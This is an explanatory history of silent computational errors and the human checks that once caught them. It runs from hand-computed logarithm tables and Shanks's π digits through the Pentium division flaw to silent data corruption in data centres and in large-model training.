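# Machine errors that went unnoticed because humans had stopped recomputing results

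## How results were checked when people did the computing

A silent error is a wrong number that a computer returns without a warning, a crash or any other sign of failure. Silent errors have come from processors, statistical packages and short scripts that researchers wrote for a single study. Some went unnoticed for years because nobody recomputed the result.

Recomputation means working out a result again from the same inputs, by hand or by machine. If both calculations contain the same mistake, their results agree and the mistake goes unnoticed. A check is independent if it does not share the likely causes of error with the computation it tests. A known-answer test takes less work, because someone only has to run the program on a problem whose correct answer is already established.

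These practices are older than electronic machines. Until the middle of the twentieth century, a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living, often in a team, producing logarithms, star positions and tables for navigators. The history of hand computing only partly supports the common assumption that these people checked everything and that the habit lapsed when machines took over.

### Double computation

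The simplest safeguard was to have two people do the same calculation separately and compare their answers. In a famous early example, the French engineer Gaspard de Prony's office computed new tables of logarithms and trigonometric functions between 1793 and 1796. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, trained calculators used them to compute starting values, and a third group filled in the numbers between using only addition and subtraction. They did the work twice, producing two manuscript sets.

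Roegel (2011), in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, estimates the labour at about 8,000 working days, assuming that one person produced 100 correct values a day. Prony gave the number of human computers as 60 to 80 at one time and 150 to 200 at another, but Roegel thinks the salary lists suggest there were never more than 20 or 25.

The two manuscripts agree closely in most places, but not in the logarithms of the numbers from 1 to 10,000. In one run of 120 values they differ in 114, mostly in the last few of nineteen decimals. The office had paid for the second computation but, it seems, never carefully compared it with the first. Adrien-Marie Legendre, one of the project's own mathematicians, later printed logarithms from one of the sets, errors included. Even where the manuscripts agree, they can be wrong. Both give the logarithm of 1082 with an 8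 instead of a 7 in the tenth decimal place, and Prony thought the older, correct value was the mistake.

The English mathematician Charles Babbage met the same difficulties in 1821, when he and the astronomer John Herschel were comparing two sets of results from separate human computers. The discrepancies so dismayed him that he wished the calculations "had been executed by steam". Swade's *Automatic Computation* treats this episode as the starting point of Babbage's calculating engines. The following year Babbage complained in a letter to the chemist Humphry Davy about the state of printed tables. A friend had corrected more than 500 errors, most of them printers' errors, in a French set of sun and moon tables, and Babbage found another while turning the pages. He also saw that double computation would not catch such errors, because two people who look up the same wrong entry will get the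 same wrong answer. An error that affects both computations because they share a part, a method or an assumption is called a common-cause error.

Dionysius Lardner, a popular lecturer on science, collected more examples in *The Calculating Engine* (1834), an article written with Babbage's help. Six errors in a Dutch table of logarithms from 1628 appeared in thirteen sets of tables published in London between 1633 and 1822, and in others from Paris, Berlin and Florence. The compilers had copied one another, so agreement between their tables did not show that the figures were right. In Lardner's other example, two people separately computed the position of the star χ Cephei for a catalogue and got the same wrong figure. A third person examined the catalogue and missed the error. The astronomer Francis Baily suspected an error and recomputed the position, but at first he made the same mistake.

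Lardner was arguing for the engines, and Swade warns that he exaggerated the problem for lecture audiences and ignored how users removed errors from tables over decades. Still, Babbage's own table of logarithms partly supports Lardner's complaint. Babbage corrected an existing French table instead of recomputing it. Readers compared the proofs with other tables nine times, but nearly all the tables available for comparison descended from the same two seventeenth-century originals. *Charles Babbage's Table of Logarithms (1827)* (Campbell-Kelly, 1987) reports that twentieth-century checkers found two serious errors and 450 errors of one unit in the last figure.

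Lardner concluded that separate computation could not ensure accuracy, and he argued for Babbage's engine as the remedy. He allowed that the check was more decisive when the people computing separately used different methods. More than a century later, Miller (1950), in *Checking by Differences—I*, held that a check was fully satisfactory only if its method was independent as well as its arithmetic.

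### Differencing a table

Differencing tested a whole table at once and required nothing harder than subtraction. The computer subtracts each entry from the next to get the first differences, subtracts each of those from its neighbour to get the second differences, and carries on. If the entries are exact values of a polynomial of degree n at equal intervals, the nth differences are all equal and the differences after that are zero. For the cubes, the third differences are always 6 and the fourth are always 0. Suppose that a clerk writes 126 where the cube of 5 should be 125:

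| | Correct table | One entry too large by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125, 216, 343, 512, 729 | 1, 8, 27, 64, 126, 216, 343, 512, 729 |
| First differences | 7, 19, 37, 61, 91, 127, 169, 217 | 7, 19, 37, 62, 90, 127, 169, 217 |
| Second differences | 12, 18, 24, 30, 36, 42, 48 | 12, 18, 25, 28, 37, 42, 48 |
| Third differences | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6, 7, 3, 9, 5, 6 |
| Fourth differences | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, −4, 6, −4, 1 |

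The faulty entry, 126, does not stand out in the table, but it produces the pattern 1, −4, 6, −4, 1 in the fourth differences. These are the binomial coefficients with alternating signs. The largest number in the pattern is level with the faulty entry, and dividing that number by 6 and changing the sign gives the correction, −1.

Logarithms are messier because each printed value may be off by half a unit in its last place from rounding. Repeated subtraction magnifies these errors until, at worst, they alone produce fourth differences of 8 units. From the tables he had examined, Leslie John Comrie, who ran Britain's Nautical Almanac Office in the early 1930s, settled on practical limits of 6 units for fourth differences, 12 for fifth and 22 for sixth. Rounding alone pushes about one difference in a hundred past these limits.

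Miller demonstrates the method on a common slip, the logarithm of 19 written as 1.27857 instead of 1.27875. The fifth differences nearby jump to −180, +182 and −89. The binomial coefficients at those positions are 10, 10 and 5, so the error is about (180 + 182 + 89) ÷ 25, or 18 units in the last place, which is exactly the difference made by swapping the 7 and the 5.

Differencing could miss an error of two units in the last figure because rounding could mask it. It was also unreliable for catching systematic errors, because someone who used a slightly wrong constant throughout would produce a smooth table of the wrong function.

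Babbage's engine would calculate tables using differences, which could also be used to check them. It would produce each new entry by adding to the previous one, so an error anywhere on a page should carry through to the last entry. The operator could therefore check the engine's work by comparing only that entry with a value worked out beforehand.

Comrie extended differencing to commercial office machines. Columbia University's history of computing notes that the early punched-card machines could only add and subtract, but those operations were enough for differencing. He also turned an American accounting machine with six registers into a working difference engine. *Scientific Computing in Great Britain* (1946) lists his discovery of errors in published tables among his main services.

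In the United States, the Mathematical Tables Project, a work-relief scheme in New York, employed 450 people by 1940 and, according to NIST, the national standards institute, produced 37 volumes. One group calculated, mostly with pencil and paper, and another routinely checked the results. NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, credits much of the project's success to its technical director, Gertrude Blanch, and says that users found few errors, if any, in the published tables. The checking seems to have worked, but the project existed to create jobs, so employing checkers served its purpose as well as adding to its cost.

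### William Shanks and the 528th decimal

William Shanks, who kept a boarding school in the north-east of England, had no such staff. Between 1850 and 1873 he calculated π to 707 decimal places by hand, using a formula that John Machin had found in 1706:

π/4 = 4 arctan(1/5) − arctan(1/239)

Each arctangent is the sum of a series, arctan x = x − x³/3 + x⁵/5 − …, and Shanks worked out 506 terms of the first series. An independent calculation published in 1854 confirmed his first 500 decimals of π, but his digits are wrong from the 528th onward.

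People accepted Shanks's digits "with unquestioning awe", according to Time magazine. The one doubter was the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who, according to Gizmodo, counted 44 sevens where chance would give about 61. He was right to be suspicious, but largely by luck, because nearly all of the shortage was in the digits Shanks got right. The first 527 decimals, which are correct, contain only 37 sevens, where about 53 would be expected.

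The later digits apparently went unchecked until 1945, when D. F. Ferguson calculated π with a different formula:

π/4 = 3 arctan(1/4) + arctan(1/20) + arctan(1/1985)

*A New Approximation to π* (Ferguson, Smith and Wrench, 1947) describes the checks on Ferguson's value of π. Ferguson obtained each power of 1/4 by dividing the last one by 16, then multiplied the result by 4,096 to see whether he got back to the power three steps earlier. His second and third arctangents should add up to arctan(5/99), so he calculated that separately, and it agreed with their sum to 710 places. Levi Smith and John Wrench meanwhile calculated π using Machin's formula, and their value matched all 710 of Ferguson's decimals.

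Ferguson traced the first error to a zero dropped from the term 1/(497 × 5⁴⁹⁷). The digits of that term repeat in a cycle of 210, so at that point Shanks only had to copy digits he already had, as Brian Hayes points out in *Pencil, Paper, and Pi* (2014). He probably skipped one. Hayes finds at least four mistakes in all, made within a few weeks in the spring of 1853.

By then the 707-place value had stood for about seventy years, and its first wrong digits had been in print for more than ninety. Nobody had ever checked Shanks's last 180 digits. Anyone with enough patience could have caught the errors, but the work was slow, and Smith spent from November 1940 to February 1944 on arctan(1/239) alone. Hayes calls the calculation more of a stunt than a contribution to research, and the correction changed hardly anything except the record.

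### Why repetition by hand ended

The ENIAC, an early electronic computer, calculated e to more than 2,000 decimal places over the Fourth of July weekend of 1949, when it would otherwise have been idle. Repeating the calculation would have taken a person years. IBM began selling its Model 701 in 1952, and by the 1960s, according to The Christian Science Monitor, machines did nearly all large-scale calculation.

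The best-known late case of a person checking a machine dates from this changeover. Early in 1962, NASA was preparing to send John Glenn into orbit on a path that electronic computers had calculated. Glenn asked for Katherine Johnson, a mathematician at the agency's Langley centre in Virginia, to check the numbers. As Johnson remembered it, he said that if she found them good, he was ready to go. She put the same figures through the same equations on a desk calculating machine, her results matched, and Glenn flew on 20 February. Her recomputation was a good test of the computers' arithmetic and programming, but it could not have exposed a fault in the equations, because she used the same ones.

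A person could still recompute one orbit. As programs grew, repeating a full run by hand would have cost far more than the original and finished long after anyone needed the result. People could also no longer follow every step, which philosophers call epistemic opacity. Repeating the work seemed less and less necessary too, because the slips that double computation was meant to catch, such as a dropped zero or two swapped digits, came from tired people copying numbers, and electronic machines seldom made them. When someone did repeat the work, as Johnson did, the machine was usually right. Dropping the second calculation was a reasonable saving as far as such slips were concerned, but machine results can go wrong in other ways.

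### Three kinds of machine error

Some errors begin in the hardware. If a chip is damaged or worn, repeating the calculation on another chip will probably expose the error. But if the design is faulty, every copy gives the same wrong answer, so repeating the calculation on a second machine of the same model won't reveal it. Intel's Pentium processor of 1994, for example, had a design fault that made it divide certain numbers incorrectly.

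Software can produce errors even on hardware that works perfectly. The programmer may have made a mistake or chosen a poor default setting (a value the software uses unless the user changes it). Running the same program on another computer will normally reproduce the error, so a separately written program has a better chance of exposing it.

In other cases the machine and the software work correctly, but the user has made a mistake, such as writing a formula that leaves out part of the data or entering a figure in the wrong units. A different program given the same instruction will return the same wrong result, so to find the mistake someone has to go back to the original data and the question the calculation was meant to answer. Such mistakes are not always easy to distinguish from software faults. When a default setting suits most problems but not the one at hand, the programmer chose the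 value and the user accepted it, often without knowing it was there.

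## The Pentium division flaw, 1994

Intel began selling the Pentium, then its most powerful processor, in 1993. Nearly every Pentium it shipped before 1995 divided certain pairs of numbers incorrectly. A given pair always produced the same wrong answer, with no warning. The fault became public in November 1994, after Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, got different sums from a Pentium and an older Intel processor. Engineers call it the FDIV bug, after the chip's instruction for dividing floating-point numbers, the format computers use for fractions and very large or very small values.

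### How the Pentium divided

The awkward part of long division is guessing the next digit of the quotient. Intel's 486 processor worked in binary, where the digit can only be 0 or 1, and produced one bit of the quotient per clock cycle. Its successor, the Pentium, used a faster method called SRT in base 4, so each step produced two bits. SRT is named after Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher, who invented it independently in the late 1950s.

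SRT can work with rough guesses because it allows negative digits. In decimal, someone who writes 3 in the tens place when the answer is 29 can correct it by writing −1 in the ones place. The Pentium chose each digit from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Multiplying the divisor by any of these takes little circuitry, since doubling a binary number only requires shifting it one place.

Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, gives the procedure. Start with a dividend p and a divisor d, both scaled to lie between 1 and 2, and call the dividend the first remainder, p₀. At each step, choose a digit qₖ, subtract that many times the divisor, and multiply what is left by 4:

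pₖ₊₁ = 4(pₖ − qₖd)

The quotient is q₀ + q₁/4 + q₂/16 + …

The remainder must always stay between −8/3 and 8/3 of the divisor. The remaining digits can add at most 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + … = 8/3, so they cannot account for a larger remainder. Deley works out in *The Pentium division Flaw* which digits keep the next remainder in range. A 2 is safe if the current remainder is between 4/3 and 8/3 of the divisor, a 1 between 1/3 and 5/3, and a 0 between −2/3 and 2/3. Negative remainders follow the same pattern with the signs reversed. Where two ranges overlap, either digit is safe.

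Because of these overlaps, the Pentium could choose a digit using only the leading bits, seven from the remainder and four from the divisor. These 11 bits selected one of 2,048 cells in a table, and the cell contained the digit. Cells for remainders that should never occur held 0, but so did five cells that should have held 2.

Suppose the remainder is just under 8/3 of the divisor. The correct digit, 2, makes the next remainder just under 4 × (8/3 − 2) = 8/3 of the divisor, which is within the limit. If the chip uses 0 instead, it subtracts nothing and multiplies by 4, so the remainder jumps to more than ten times the divisor. Later digits can make up for at most 8/3 of the divisor. In December 1994 Gwennap, in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, described the method as "somewhat self-correcting". Edelman calls this a popular misconception, because the method allows a choice of digits where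 their ranges overlap but never recovers from a digit whose range doesn't include the remainder.

### A worked example

The best-known failure is 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727. Tim Coe, a chip designer at another company, found it, and *Inside the Pentium FDIV Bug* (Coe, 1995) works through it digit by digit in base 4. In decimal, the scaled dividend is about 1.0004. The scaled divisor is just under 1.5, so the remainder has to stay below a limit just under 4.

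| Step | Remainder at the start | Digit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0004 | 1 |
| 2 | −1.9985 | −1 |
| 3 | −1.9942 | −1 |
| 4 | −1.9766 | −1 |
| 5 | −1.9065 | −1 |
| 6 | −1.6259 | −1 |
| 7 | −0.5036 | −1 |
| 8 | 3.9857 | 2 |
| 9 | 3.9427 | 0 (should be 2) |
| 10 | −0.2291 (should be 3.7709) | 0 (should be 2) |

At step 9 the chip should subtract twice the divisor but subtracts nothing, and multiplying the remainder by 4 gives 15.7709. The circuit that holds the remainder can only hold values from −8 to just under 8, so the number wraps round, losing 16, and becomes −0.2291. Because that is an acceptable remainder, the division carries on normally to the end. The chip returns 1.333739069 instead of the correct answer, 1.333820449.

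By step 9 the chip has multiplied by 4 nine times, so losing 16 at that step is equivalent to losing 16/4⁹, or 1/16,384, from the scaled dividend. That is 256 in the original dividend, so the Pentium gives the correct quotient for a different problem, 4,195,579 ÷ 3,145,727.

Multiplying the quotient by the divisor exposes the error. If x ÷ y is right, then x − y × (x ÷ y) should be 0, apart from rounding. For Coe's numbers, a faulty Pentium gives 256. The test works because multiplication on the Pentium did not use the faulty table. Anyone with a spreadsheet could run it, and it takes only one multiplication and one subtraction. It must allow for rounding, however. In an introduction to Coe's article, the programmer Andrew Schulman tried the same calculation on a $20 eight-digit calculator and got back 4,195,834.8, which is 0.2 too low, although the calculator was working correctly.

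Coe had no Pentium when he found the example. A programmer named Andreas Kaiser had used one to compute the reciprocals of about 25 billion random numbers and had posted the 23 that failed. Coe wrote them out in binary, inferred how the chip divided and predicted a pair of numbers whose division would give a much larger error. He then drove to a computer shop, did the division on a display model and multiplied the result by the divisor to check it.

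MathWorks, which makes the numerical software MATLAB, at first planned to check every division by multiplying the quotient by the divisor. *Pentium Division Bug Revisited*, by the company's founder, describes a method that needed less computation, which MathWorks found with help from Coe and others. The software checked the divisor before dividing and, if it had a risky pattern of bits, multiplied both numbers by 15/16. This leaves the quotient unchanged but gives the divisor a safe bit pattern.

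### How the table came to be wrong

Intel explained the fault in a 31-page white paper of 30 November 1994, *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor* (Sharangpani and Barton, 1994). According to the paper, Intel's engineers generated a correct table and wrote a script to load it into the chip's circuitry, but a mistake in the script left out a few entries.

Thirty years later, Ken Shirriff examined the chip under a microscope and reconstructed the table from the pattern of transistors. He reports in *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) that 16 entries were missing, 11 of which the chip could never reach, and attributes all 16 to one mathematical mistake.

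The mistake has to do with how the Pentium stored remainders. Carrying digits takes time, so the chip kept each remainder as two numbers, a sum and a set of carries not yet added to it. To find the right cell in the table, it truncated both numbers and added them, which could put the lookup one cell too low. Each cell therefore had to hold a digit that also worked for remainders that belonged in the cell above, so the designers had to lower some of the table's boundaries by 1/8. Shirriff found that they had also lowered the top boundary, which should have stayed where it was.

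The missing entries follow that wrongly lowered line exactly, which would be unlikely if a script had dropped them by accident. Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, had already suspected a misplaced boundary, though he could not see the table. Shirriff's account is more convincing than Intel's because it is based on the chip itself, but he can only guess why Intel gave a different one. He suspects that the "script" was really the program that generated the table, which would make Intel's statement technically true but misleading.

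If the script had dropped entries from a correct table, Intel could have caught the error by comparing the chip with the original, but if the original was wrong, the two would have matched. The Pentium had a built-in test that computed a checksum of the whole table, but as Shirriff points out, it could only confirm that the chip held the values Intel intended.

Ordinary testing was unlikely to find the fault either, because the chip hardly ever reached the five bad cells among the 2,048. In Coe's example, the remainder at step 8, 3.9857, already belongs to a faulty cell, but the chip cut the two stored numbers short and so looked up the cell below, which correctly held a 2. Edelman proves that the chip can reach a bad cell only from the one directly beneath it, and only if the fifth to tenth bits of the divisor after the binary point are all 1s. The chip also cannot reach a bad cell before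 the ninth step, so the first eight digits in base 4 are always right and the error is never more than about 6 parts in 100,000.

Even a divisor that can trigger the flaw usually gives the right answer. Ventium's *The r4 SRT divider and the FDIV bug* describes a modern reconstruction of the Pentium's divider that returns Coe's wrong answer because of the faulty table alone. The reconstruction correctly divides 7,654,321 by the same divisor, 3,145,727.

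Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, notes that testers often try to exercise every part of a design but will not write a test for a table entry they believe the chip can never reach. Random tests don't depend on that belief, but they would have needed billions of divisions to hit the fault. Shirriff adds that Intel would have caught the errors before selling the chip if they had been more common, and that no customer would have noticed them if they had been much rarer.

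### Nicely's search

Nicely was counting prime numbers, not testing processors. He was particularly counting twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 29 and 31, and adding up their reciprocals. The sum approaches a limit that mathematicians know only roughly. The calculation began in early 1993 and ran on several computers at once, most of them 486s. He added a Pentium in March 1994.

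He had built several checks into the work, which he describes in *Pentium FDIV flaw* (Nicely, 2011). Along with the unknown quantities, the program computed some that others had already published, such as the number of primes below a given limit, which provided a known-answer test throughout the calculation. The program also computed each reciprocal twice, once with the processor's floating-point circuits and once to 26 decimal places using integer arithmetic.

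On 13 June 1994 Nicely found that his count of the primes below 20 trillion disagreed with the published value. He assumed the mistake was his and spent the summer checking some 3,000 lines of code. The fault he found was in Borland's C++ compiler, the software that translated his program into instructions for the processor. With certain settings, it produced incorrect instructions. For a while he thought this explained the discrepancy, and on 10 September he started running a revised program.

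On 4 October he noticed a new discrepancy between the Pentium and a 486. Their sums of reciprocals for the first trillion numbers differed by far more than rounding could explain. He repeatedly halved the range until he had narrowed the problem to one pair of twin primes, 824,633,702,441 and 824,633,702,443. The Pentium got their reciprocals wrong from about the ninth significant digit.

Comparing the two methods of computing reciprocals had not revealed the fault, because their sums differed on the Pentium by less than Nicely expected from rounding. The integer method turned out to use floating-point arithmetic in a few places, so the same fault made its results slightly wrong too. Checks against the published prime count and the second type of processor exposed the problem.

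Nicely still had to show that the processor was to blame, and in October he ruled out the alternatives:

| Possible cause | What Nicely tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The compiler | Repeated the division in another programming language and in a spreadsheet | Error remained |
| The motherboard | Used a second Pentium with a board from another manufacturer | Error remained |
| The PCI bus, which connects the computer's parts | Ran the test on a 486 with the same type of bus | No error |
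| The floating-point circuits | Switched them off on the Pentium | Error disappeared |
| A fault limited to the two Pentiums he had used | Tried a third on display in an office-supply shop | Error remained |

The search was messier than the table suggests. Once, the error persisted even when the floating-point circuits seemed to be switched off, probably because Nicely had not disabled them properly. By 22 October he was certain. He now thinks the same circuit caused the wrong prime count in June, through an instruction that computes remainders.

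Thomas Nicely telephoned Intel's technical support on 24 October. Six days later, Intel had only informally acknowledged that its staff had reproduced the error, so he emailed about a dozen people and magazines and asked them to check other Pentiums for it. One recipient forwarded the message, it reached an online forum, and on 7 November the trade paper Electronic Engineering Times published the story.

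Intel's engineers had already found the flaw months earlier, while testing a later processor. Nicely dates this to May or June 1994. Shirriff found one book that gives May and another that gives the summer, and he suspects that people inside the company discovered it more than once. Intel had corrected the design without telling customers. *Pentium Crosses the Great Divide*, in Dr. Dobb's, quotes Intel's spokesman as saying that the flaw "doesn't even qualify as an errata". The public learned of the flaw more than a year after the chip's release, and Intel could have disclosed it several months earlier.

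### How often did it happen?

Intel's white paper estimated that the chip would get about one in 9 billion random divisions wrong. It assumed that a typical spreadsheet user did 1,000 divisions a day, and so would meet an error once in 27,000 years. (These rounded figures give about 25,000.) The argument was about whether the numbers people divide are anything like random. The rate for random numbers was not much in dispute, and Nicely's own calculations agreed with it to within a factor of ten.

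On 12 December 1994 IBM Research (1994) published a study arguing that the numbers people divide in practice are not random. For example, when a computer subtracts 1.1 from 4.1, it displays 3 but stores a number very slightly below 3, because neither 1.1 nor 4.1 has an exact binary form. In binary, the stored number contains a long run of 1s, the pattern that makes a divisor risky. IBM estimated that simple sums in dollars and cents produce a risky divisor about once in 1,000 times, and that about one dividend in 100,000 would then trigger the flaw, giving one error in 100 million divisions. IBM also assumed that the average user recalculates continuously for 15 minutes a day, performing 4.2 million divisions, and would therefore see an error every 24 days.

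IBM's worked example was a $96,000 contract lasting 22.5 months. After tax at 14⅔ percent, the pay comes to $43,690.67 a year, but the Pentium calculated $43,690.53.

IBM, which also made a competing processor, stopped selling Pentium computers the same day. Gwennap found IBM's estimate of how often errors would occur unconvincing. It left out ordinary whole numbers, which are the most common values and cannot trigger the error directly. Recalculating a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions, and Gwennap doubted that any spreadsheet could contain 4.2 million different numbers in a day. He argued that if errors were as frequent as IBM estimated, many more users would have noticed. But he thought that engineers and others who did heavy calculation were almost certain to encounter the flaw at least once in the life of their machines.

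Pratt tested division on the results of earlier calculations instead of on random numbers. He started with the number 1 and applied random additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions, putting the results back into a pool of 750,000 numbers. He ran a second copy with the division error corrected and compared the two. The flaw caused errors in 12 of about 50 million divisions, or one in 4 million, which is more than a thousand times as often as with random numbers.

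The errors also spread. No new discrepancies appeared during the second half of that run. Then a thirteenth error combined with the remains of an earlier one, and about 1,700 more wrong values followed before the disturbance died away. Counting these values raises the error rate to about one in 30,000 divisions.

Pratt found the highest error rates with what he called "bruised integers", small whole numbers reduced by a millionth. The Pentium computes 4.999999 ÷ 14.999999 as 0.333329 instead of 0.33333329. Shirriff regards such cases as contrived, because someone whose numbers are already off by a millionth has little reason to complain about slightly more inaccuracy. This is a fair reply to the most alarming figures, but not to 4.1 − 1.1, where the deviation is tiny and comes from the computer's normal rounding. In Stanford University News Service's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely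 with application*, Pratt put the error rate anywhere from one in 40 billion to one in a few thousand, depending on the program.

Experience supports the lower estimates. Nicely points out that about a million people had used Pentiums for over a year without noticing the error before he reported it. For five years his college left faulty chips in two public computers and offered a reward to anyone who encountered the flaw without trying to trigger it, but nobody claimed the reward.

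People can report only the errors they see. Gwennap notes that more than 80 percent of the errors would have fallen beyond the sixth significant digit, where few users look. Pratt called the flaw "maximally insidious" because its largest errors were still small enough to pass unnoticed in a column of figures. The lack of reports is therefore good evidence that the flaw did little visible damage, but much weaker evidence about how often it caused errors. Nicely also recognized that either the error was inconsequential for almost everyone or almost everyone was extremely sloppy.

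A single division would have been easy to check, but *The Pentium Problem* records complaints from many users that they could not tell whether the flaw had affected them without repeating huge calculations on other computers. Schools teach students to check a division by multiplying back, but accounts of the affair do not suggest that users had ever routinely done this with their processors' results, so a lapsed habit does not explain why the flaw went unnoticed.

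### The recall

At first, Intel offered replacements only to customers who could persuade it that they needed the accuracy, a policy that caused more anger than the flaw itself. On 20 December, after weeks of bad publicity and after IBM had stopped shipping Pentium computers, Intel agreed to replace the chip for anyone who asked. In January 1995 it announced a $475 million charge against its earnings. Its *Pentium® Processor Replacement Program* (1998) explained that Intel would grind up the returned chips to recover their gold, tungsten and aluminium.

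The repair was simple. Intel put a 2 in every unused cell next to the faulty boundary and beyond it, which removed the jagged edge and made the circuit about a third smaller. As far as anyone knows, the flaw had little effect on existing results. Shirriff could find no convincing case of anyone but Nicely noticing the error in real use, though Gwennap advised mathematicians to redo any sensitive work they had done on a Pentium.

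Nicely thought the recall made sense as public relations but was a waste of resources. He estimated that the flaw would affect fewer than 1 percent of users and that correcting it was not worth more than $100 million. He thought a wrong result on a Pentium was 1,000 to 1,000,000 times more likely to come from software than from the processor. He gave no calculation for that range, but in his own search he had found a compiler fault before the processor flaw.

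He recommended doing any calculation that could affect someone's life or health twice, preferably with different processors, operating systems and programs. He followed this advice himself and in later years found more than fifty other machine errors, mostly from faulty memory and disks. In several cases he had no reason to doubt the result until a second machine gave a different one.

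## Processors and compilers that corrupt results in data centres

Every Pentium with the faulty table made the same mistakes, so once Nicely had published an example, any owner could test for the flaw. Engineers in data centres have since found hardware errors that differ from one chip to the next. A manufacturing defect in a single chip is usually the cause, and it often affects only one of the chip's many cores, the units that can each run a program. Nearly all other chips of the same model work correctly. The bad core may fail only with certain numbers or sequences of instructions, or only at certain temperatures and voltages. Its errors leave no entry in any log, and engineers call them silent data corruption.

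Repeating a calculation on another core would normally expose the error, but a data centre does far too many to repeat them all, and nothing indicates which ones to check.

### Missing files at Meta

Facebook, now Meta, began investigating such errors in 2018. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes one case in detail. The company stored files compressed and decompressed them on request across many machines. Before decompressing a file, the software calculated its size to check that it was greater than zero. One machine sometimes calculated a size of 0 for files that were not empty, so the software skipped them and did not write them to the output database. Other programs later couldn't find the files and reported data loss.

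The engineers recorded every step on every machine and traced the losses to one computer, whose own logs showed nothing wrong. The failures seemed random as long as the program used several cores at once. When the engineers restricted it to one core at a time, they found that core 59 consistently got certain powers of 1.1 wrong. The program rounded its results down to whole numbers:

| Calculation | Correct result | Result on the faulty processor |
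|---|---|---|
| 1.1⁻³ | 0 | 1 |
| 1.1³ | 1 | 0 |
| 1.1⁵² | 142 | 142 |
| 1.1⁵³ | 156 | 0 |
| 1.1¹⁰⁷ | 26,854 | 32,809 |

To find the instruction responsible, the engineers needed to see the machine instructions the processor was running. These were hard to get because the program was written in Scala, which the computer translates into machine instructions only while the program is running. Their first listing ran to 430,000 lines. They cut this to the 60 lines needed to produce the error, then used this short test to find other machines with the same defect.

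Anyone could have checked 1.1⁵³ in seconds on another core or a calculator. But Meta's machines did millions of such calculations every day, and nobody had a reason to check that one until files went missing. By 2021 the company had tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of faulty processors.

### How common are faulty chips?

Google reported the same problem that year in *Cores that don't count* (2021), in which Govindaraju and others called such cores "mercurial" and put the rate at a few per several thousand machines. According to a summary by the blogger kevins981, *#18 Cores that don't count* (2021), they noticed the problem when servers started producing wrong results after a harmless change to a program made them use certain instructions more often. A programmer would naturally suspect the change. The fact that a machine worked when it was new is little assurance,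 because the errors could appear long after installation, according to Slashdot's *How Reliable Are Modern CPUs?*

Google has since published more exact figures. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 5,000 chips per million pass the manufacturer's tests but later prove defective, whereas the industry expects 500 at most. About 1,000 per million silently corrupt results. That rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 types of machine, and newer types were not clearly better. These are minimum figures because the tests miss some bad chips. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) gives a similar rate for Meta, about one machine in 1,000.

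Even a faulty processor gives correct results nearly all the time. When Google tested processors it knew were faulty, the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every seven weeks. The rate was slightly higher for AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Manufacturers can rarely spend more than several minutes testing a chip. They choose voltages and temperatures that should expose defects sooner, but a few minutes of ordinary work would almost never reveal a chip with such a low error rate.

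For one widely used type of server, Mitra and colleagues report how Google found its defective machines, including those that crashed instead of giving wrong results. Each row counts only machines that the methods above it had missed:

| Method | Share of defective machines found |
|---|---|
| Tests before the machine entered service | 12% |
| Later tests, during idle time or while the machine was out of use | 29% |
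| Investigation of crashes and other suspicious events | 49% |
| Checks built into application software | 10% |

The third method can find silent errors too, because a chip that corrupts results may also crash, though chips that never crash are harder to catch.

Proving that a chip is defective can take several months. Google sends fewer than 10 percent of the faulty chips it finds back to the manufacturers for analysis, and in 36 percent of those cases the manufacturer cannot reproduce the fault. Nicely could confirm his error on a third Pentium in a shop, but a defect in a single chip may not show up on any other machine.

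### Corruption during AI training

Training a large language model can occupy thousands of accelerator chips for months. Typically, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes different text. At every step, each group calculates a gradient, which indicates how to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The groups then combine their gradients and all make the same adjustment, so one faulty chip can affect every copy.

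In its 2023 report on the *Gemini* models, Google wrote that it expected silent corruption to affect training every week or two. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 graphics processors and attributed six of the 419 unexpected interruptions in one 54-day stretch to silent corruption, or one every nine days. At the rates Google published in 2025, that many chips would include about 16 bad ones, which together would make an error roughly every three days. These figures are reasonably close, given that companies remove many bad chips before training starts and Meta's six cases include only errors that somebody noticed.

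In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues studied how the errors affect a model. A cloud company lent them 15 nodes (machines containing several accelerators) that had failed its tests. One was a known-answer test, a short training run whose correct results the company had already calculated. The researchers paired each faulty node with a healthy one and trained the same model on both. They used a compiler that fixed the order of every operation, because computer arithmetic rounds differently when the order changes. Healthy nodes then gave identical numbers, so any difference had to come from the faulty hardware.

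When the researchers compared the results of each stage of the calculation, they found no errors on three of the 15 nodes, but on the worst node nearly 3 percent of the values from one type of stage were wrong. Even so, the error in that node's gradients never exceeded 5.1 percent of their correct size. During training from scratch, the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, was nearly identical on faulty and healthy nodes, but the weights diverged. On one faulty node, the weights matched exactly for the first 450 steps.

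This drift was mostly harmless. The researchers also fine-tuned an existing model, training it further to answer particular kinds of questions. Most faulty nodes produced models about as accurate as the healthy node's. Their answers differed from the healthy model's no more than did those of a second healthy model trained on the same examples in a different order. But in one test the loss jumped on three nodes. Two recovered because training continued long enough. On the third, the jump came near the end, and the finished model got every question wrong, while the healthy node's model answered 91 percent correctly.

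Each model in the experiment trained entirely on a faulty node, which overstates the danger of having one bad node among thousands, but the runs were much shorter than commercial ones, which understates it. Measuring the errors also made them rarer. One node hardly ever went wrong when the researchers compared results after every stage, but it was wrong every time when they compared only once per training step. The frequent comparisons kept the chips less busy, which the researchers think reduced the number of errors.

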